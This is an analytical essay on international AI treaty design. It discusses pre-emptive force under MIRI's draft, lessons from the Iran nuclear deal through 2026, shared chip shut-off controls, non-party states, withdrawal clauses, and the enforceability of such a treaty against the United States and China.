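The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other. The Security Council can authorise an exception, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that self-defence includes stopping an imminent attack, but far fewer accept force against a danger that might develop later. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

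Article XII of MIRI's draft would allow pre-emptive force to stop the development of artificial superintelligence. Any party with "credible evidence" that a state or group is building it, or imminently intends to, could take Protective Actions against parties or non-parties. These include sabotaging computers through cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

Except in an emergency, the party would have to try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council before acting. Its action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and limit harm to civilians. It could not be used to change a government or take territory. The party would publish a statement, if possible when the action starts, naming the targets and the conditions for stopping. Other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would review the action.

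Scher and colleagues think states would threaten such action anyway, once they understood the danger. They argue that writing the threat into the treaty makes it a clearer deterrent and allows states to agree limits on it. If one superintelligence could kill everyone, a government could not reasonably wait for an armed attack to begin before acting.

The parties cannot create a new exception to the UN Charter by agreeing on one, because Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over those in other treaties. States that join have arguably consented to strikes on their own territory, though lawyers disagree about how far consent given so far in advance can go. Non-parties have given no such consent. The draft cites the sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for acting against a state that has withdrawn, but the Security Council imposed those sanctions, and they did not authorise an attack.

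Article XII could also start the kind of war that the treaty is meant to prevent. A single government would judge the evidence, and it might be wrong or use the article as a pretext. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, China would be supposed not to treat the attack as a provocation. The review would offer little protection, since the United States could block a finding against itself. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, has a larger council that could at least outvote the United States.

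Strikes on a nuclear power would be especially dangerous because they could lead to nuclear war. India and Pakistan exchanged missile strikes for four days in May 2025 and then stopped without using nuclear weapons, but few leaders would want to take that risk over an uncertain intelligence report. Protective Actions are therefore most credible against countries without nuclear weapons, but the countries most able to build superintelligence have them.

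Sabotage may be less likely to escalate, but it usually only delays a project. Stuxnet, malware attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed many Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. The attacker must also be able to find and reach the target. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that states might agree not to put data centres in bunkers or submarines, so that secret or hardened projects would not undermine deterrence.

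It would be safer for the treaty to list only responses that do not involve military force. Governments would keep whatever right of self-defence existing law gives them, but they would not have promised in advance to accept each other's air strikes.

### Iran: from the 2015 agreement to late 2026

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons, and stockpile no more than 300 kilograms. The IAEA would monitor its facilities closely.

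The Iran nuclear deal prevented permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to block the return of UN sanctions. If a participant complained that Iran was seriously violating the deal, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could force their return by vetoing that vote. An AI treaty could use the same device, known as snapback, to stop chip deliveries automatically.

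Snapback did nothing to keep the United States in the agreement. President Trump withdrew the country in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was respecting the limits. He objected that the limits were temporary and did not cover missiles. He reimposed American sanctions, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection duties. Israel attacked Iran the next day. American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency. In August, Britain, France and Germany triggered the "snapback", the process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran. The sanctions formally returned in September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

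Another war began on 28 February 2026, with new strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In September the IAEA's board again reported Iran to the Security Council. Twenty-three of its 35 members voted in favour, and Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*.

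By 19 November, inspectors had still not returned to the Iranian sites bombed in June 2025 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The IAEA could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. It also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had never inspected (JNS, *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*). Iran, Russia and China argued that full inspections could resume only when the attacks and threats ended. Four Western governments replied that a state may not suspend its inspection duties on its own (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*).

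Iran remains a party to the NPT, but its politicians are debating whether to leave. In October a hardline faction argued that the recent wars proved Iran's need for nuclear weapons, according to Khatiri's *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, asked the authorities to study withdrawal, La Nouvelle Tribune reports in *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026).

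The strikes damaged Iran's enrichment plants and may well have delayed a bomb. Iran is not known to have built one. But the strikes also left inspectors knowing much less. According to Antena 3's *Iranul plănuiește retragerea din tratatul care interzice producerea de noi arme nucleare*, Bloomberg reported in the summer, citing an IAEA document, that the risk of a secret Iranian weapon had risen since the February strikes.

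This problem would be worse with AI. A data centre above ground is easier to destroy than an enrichment plant inside a mountain, but staff can copy a model's parameters onto a few drives and take them elsewhere. After an air strike, the other parties might have no data centre to inspect and might not know who still had a copy of the model.

Iran's experience also makes it harder to persuade a state to accept limits. Iran was complying when it lost much of the promised economic benefit, and it was attacked while still in the NPT. A state considering an AI treaty would want protection against both, such as benefits that continue unless an independent panel finds a breach. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has proposed "gradual, technical steps" to let inspectors back in and build confidence for a wider deal, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear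 material* (2026). Even that is difficult while American and Iranian forces are exchanging fire, as they were that week.

### Shared shut-off controls

A treaty would depend less on sanctions and bombs if the parties could switch off each other's AI chips. Several proposals call for building this ability into the chips or deciding in advance where to put them.

| Proposal | How the chips stop | Main weakness |
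|---|---|---|
| Council control | The Executive Council disables chips whose use nobody can verify | The United States or China can veto it |
| Mutual killswitch | Either power permanently shuts off the other's clusters | One mistaken or hostile order could cripple an industry |
| Shared licences | Chips stop unless several parties keep approving their operation | One party could withhold approval to win an unrelated dispute |
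| Sites in third countries | Other states seize or destroy the machines | The host country becomes a target for pressure |
| Rule-enforcing chips | A secure processor blocks forbidden computations | Someone may secretly defeat it |

The draft by Scher and colleagues includes council control as one possible form of verification. They mention killswitches, shared licences and third-country sites only as options for governments worried about withdrawals. Rule-enforcing chips come from a separate proposal in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, which Ammann helped to write. The parties would set the rules together, and the chip would check its own computations without revealing confidential data.

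A killswitch is the strongest deterrent because one country can use it immediately and alone. That also makes it the most dangerous, since hackers could try to steal the codes and a government might use it at the start of a war. Third-country sites need no new technology, but neither leading power is likely to keep its most important computers abroad.

Shared licences look the most promising. If each licence lasted 60 or 90 days, a state that expelled inspectors would lose the use of its chips gradually, which would leave time to negotiate. The parties could also restore that use, and under the rules on countermeasures, measures should be reversible where possible. To prevent blackmail, renewal could be automatic unless an independent panel found a violation. This would weaken the control somewhat, but governments would be more likely to accept the licences.

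Such controls would not cover unmodified chips or chips that a state secretly made without the lock. Finke therefore assumes that no shared shut-off will exist and that the great powers will comply mainly to protect their reputations. This is sensible for a treaty signed soon, because secure chips with the lock are not ready.

### States that never join

A non-party that trains a model above the limit has not broken any promise, so parties cannot use countermeasures against it on that ground. They can still refuse to trade with it if their other agreements allow this.

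A single state outside the treaty could do a lot of damage. MIRI warns that companies might move forbidden research to such a state, and that even a few skilled researchers who followed could greatly strengthen its projects. Firms outside the treaty could also undercut those that pay to comply. The cost of monitoring non-parties would fall most heavily on the first members, which gives every state a reason to join late.

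MIRI's proposal would reward members with access to shared computing clusters and offer poorer countries technical help. Members would have to ban AI services from non-parties and deny those countries AI chips and chipmaking equipment. They would also have to forbid their citizens and companies from helping with banned research anywhere. Because chips wear out and become obsolete, a non-party's existing stock would matter less each year. Denying chips works well against a country that cannot make its own, but poorly against one with a growing chip industry, such as China.

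The Montreal Protocol used similar pressure. Its parties stopped importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-party could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the same limits. Every member of the UN had joined by 2009.

That success owed a lot to affordable substitutes for CFCs, and advanced AI has no obvious substitute. Scher compares a CFC market of around $10 billion with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion in 2025. This exaggerates the difference, because it compares an industry's sales with one company's value, but the incentive to stay outside an AI treaty would still be much greater than it was with CFCs.

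The "Secure Chips Agreement" proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) resembles the ozone rule. Its members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to states that an international agency had found compliant with its safeguards. Signing would not be enough to get chips, and a state reluctant to join could still qualify for them by accepting inspection. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that export controls are hard to keep effective if a member later decides to break them. The chips it bought as a member would already be on its territory.

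### Leaving the treaty

Most arms-control treaties have an exit clause like the NPT's. If a treaty has no such clause, the Vienna Convention allows a state to withdraw only if all the parties consent, the parties intended to permit withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

A state can also argue that circumstances have fundamentally changed. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must affect an essential reason for their consent and radically transform what they still have to do. Finke thinks the most likely example is a non-party that gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties have. But if the treaty contained rules about non-parties, the parties would have foreseen that danger.

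Courts are reluctant to accept the argument. Hungary used it to justify abandoning a 1977 agreement with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube, citing political change, lower expected profits and new environmental knowledge. The International Court of Justice rejected the claim in 1997. A government that had merely become more optimistic about AI would probably lose too.

Finke recommends letting states leave an AI treaty on four months' notice. He imagines a non-party that was far behind but has obtained enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such construction took about four months, so a party that gave notice when building began could resume training before the non-party caught up. About 72 percent of the 86 agreements in a study he cites have longer notice periods. If no non-party had a realistic chance of building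 frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

Scher and colleagues want a 12-month withdrawal period because they are more worried about the state that leaves. During that year, the state would have to remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable. They acknowledge that this requirement goes beyond the earlier withdrawal rules they know of. It would stop a state from collecting chips as a member and using them after it left, as North Korea did with nuclear technology. But a great power determined to leave would be unlikely to give up the machines it wanted to use.

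A state can also use the notice period to prepare. In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships. Its navy was already planning the Yamato class, the largest battleships ever built, and began building the first in 1937.

Four months is a reasonable period if inspections and all limits continue until the last day, but a state should not be able to leave during an investigation. Under the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, a withdrawing state that is at war remains bound until the conflict ends. The parties to an AI treaty could likewise delay withdrawal until inspectors had finished any open case, up to a fixed maximum. After leaving, a state would remain responsible for breaches it committed as a member.

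### Can a treaty bind the United States or China?

Neither the United States nor China has much to fear from an international court or the Security Council. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance with the International Court of Justice's judgment in favour of Nicaragua. In 2016 China rejected an arbitral ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. The United States has also withdrawn from several agreements it helped negotiate, including the Paris climate agreement twice.

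Powerful states respond to pressure from states that can hurt them. President George W. Bush imposed tariffs on steel imports in 2002 and lifted them in December 2003, after a World Trade Organization ruling against them and a European threat to retaliate against about $2 billion of American exports. In October 2025 China announced broad export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for many electronic products. Within weeks, the United States and China agreed to suspend several of their newest trade restrictions for a year.

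Powerful states also keep agreements that restrain a rival. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 while each country's inspectors monitored the other. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating. No court could have compelled either side to obey, but for many years each gained more from the treaty than it expected to gain by leaving.

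The size of the American lead affects whether an AI pause could work the same way. Scher and colleagues estimate, from comparisons of models in 2025, that a pause by the US alone would gain about six months. Finke cites a 2026 estimate that American models are around seven months ahead. These figures measure how far Chinese models trail American ones, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen after a pause. Chinese developers might slow down without new American models to learn from, or speed up if they saw a chance to lead.

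An American lead of only seven months is a strong argument against an indefinite American pause that China does not join. It is a much weaker argument against a joint treaty, because a country with so short a lead cannot count on winning a race. While behind, China would gain from a halt only if it believed the United States had really stopped. Each country could also deter the other by keeping the ability to resume training, although this would shorten the breakout time.

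Scher and colleagues expect that a pause by the United States and China alone would last only until the next closest country caught up, probably in a couple of years. So before then, the two governments would have to bring in the other countries with large stocks of chips or cut off their chip supply.
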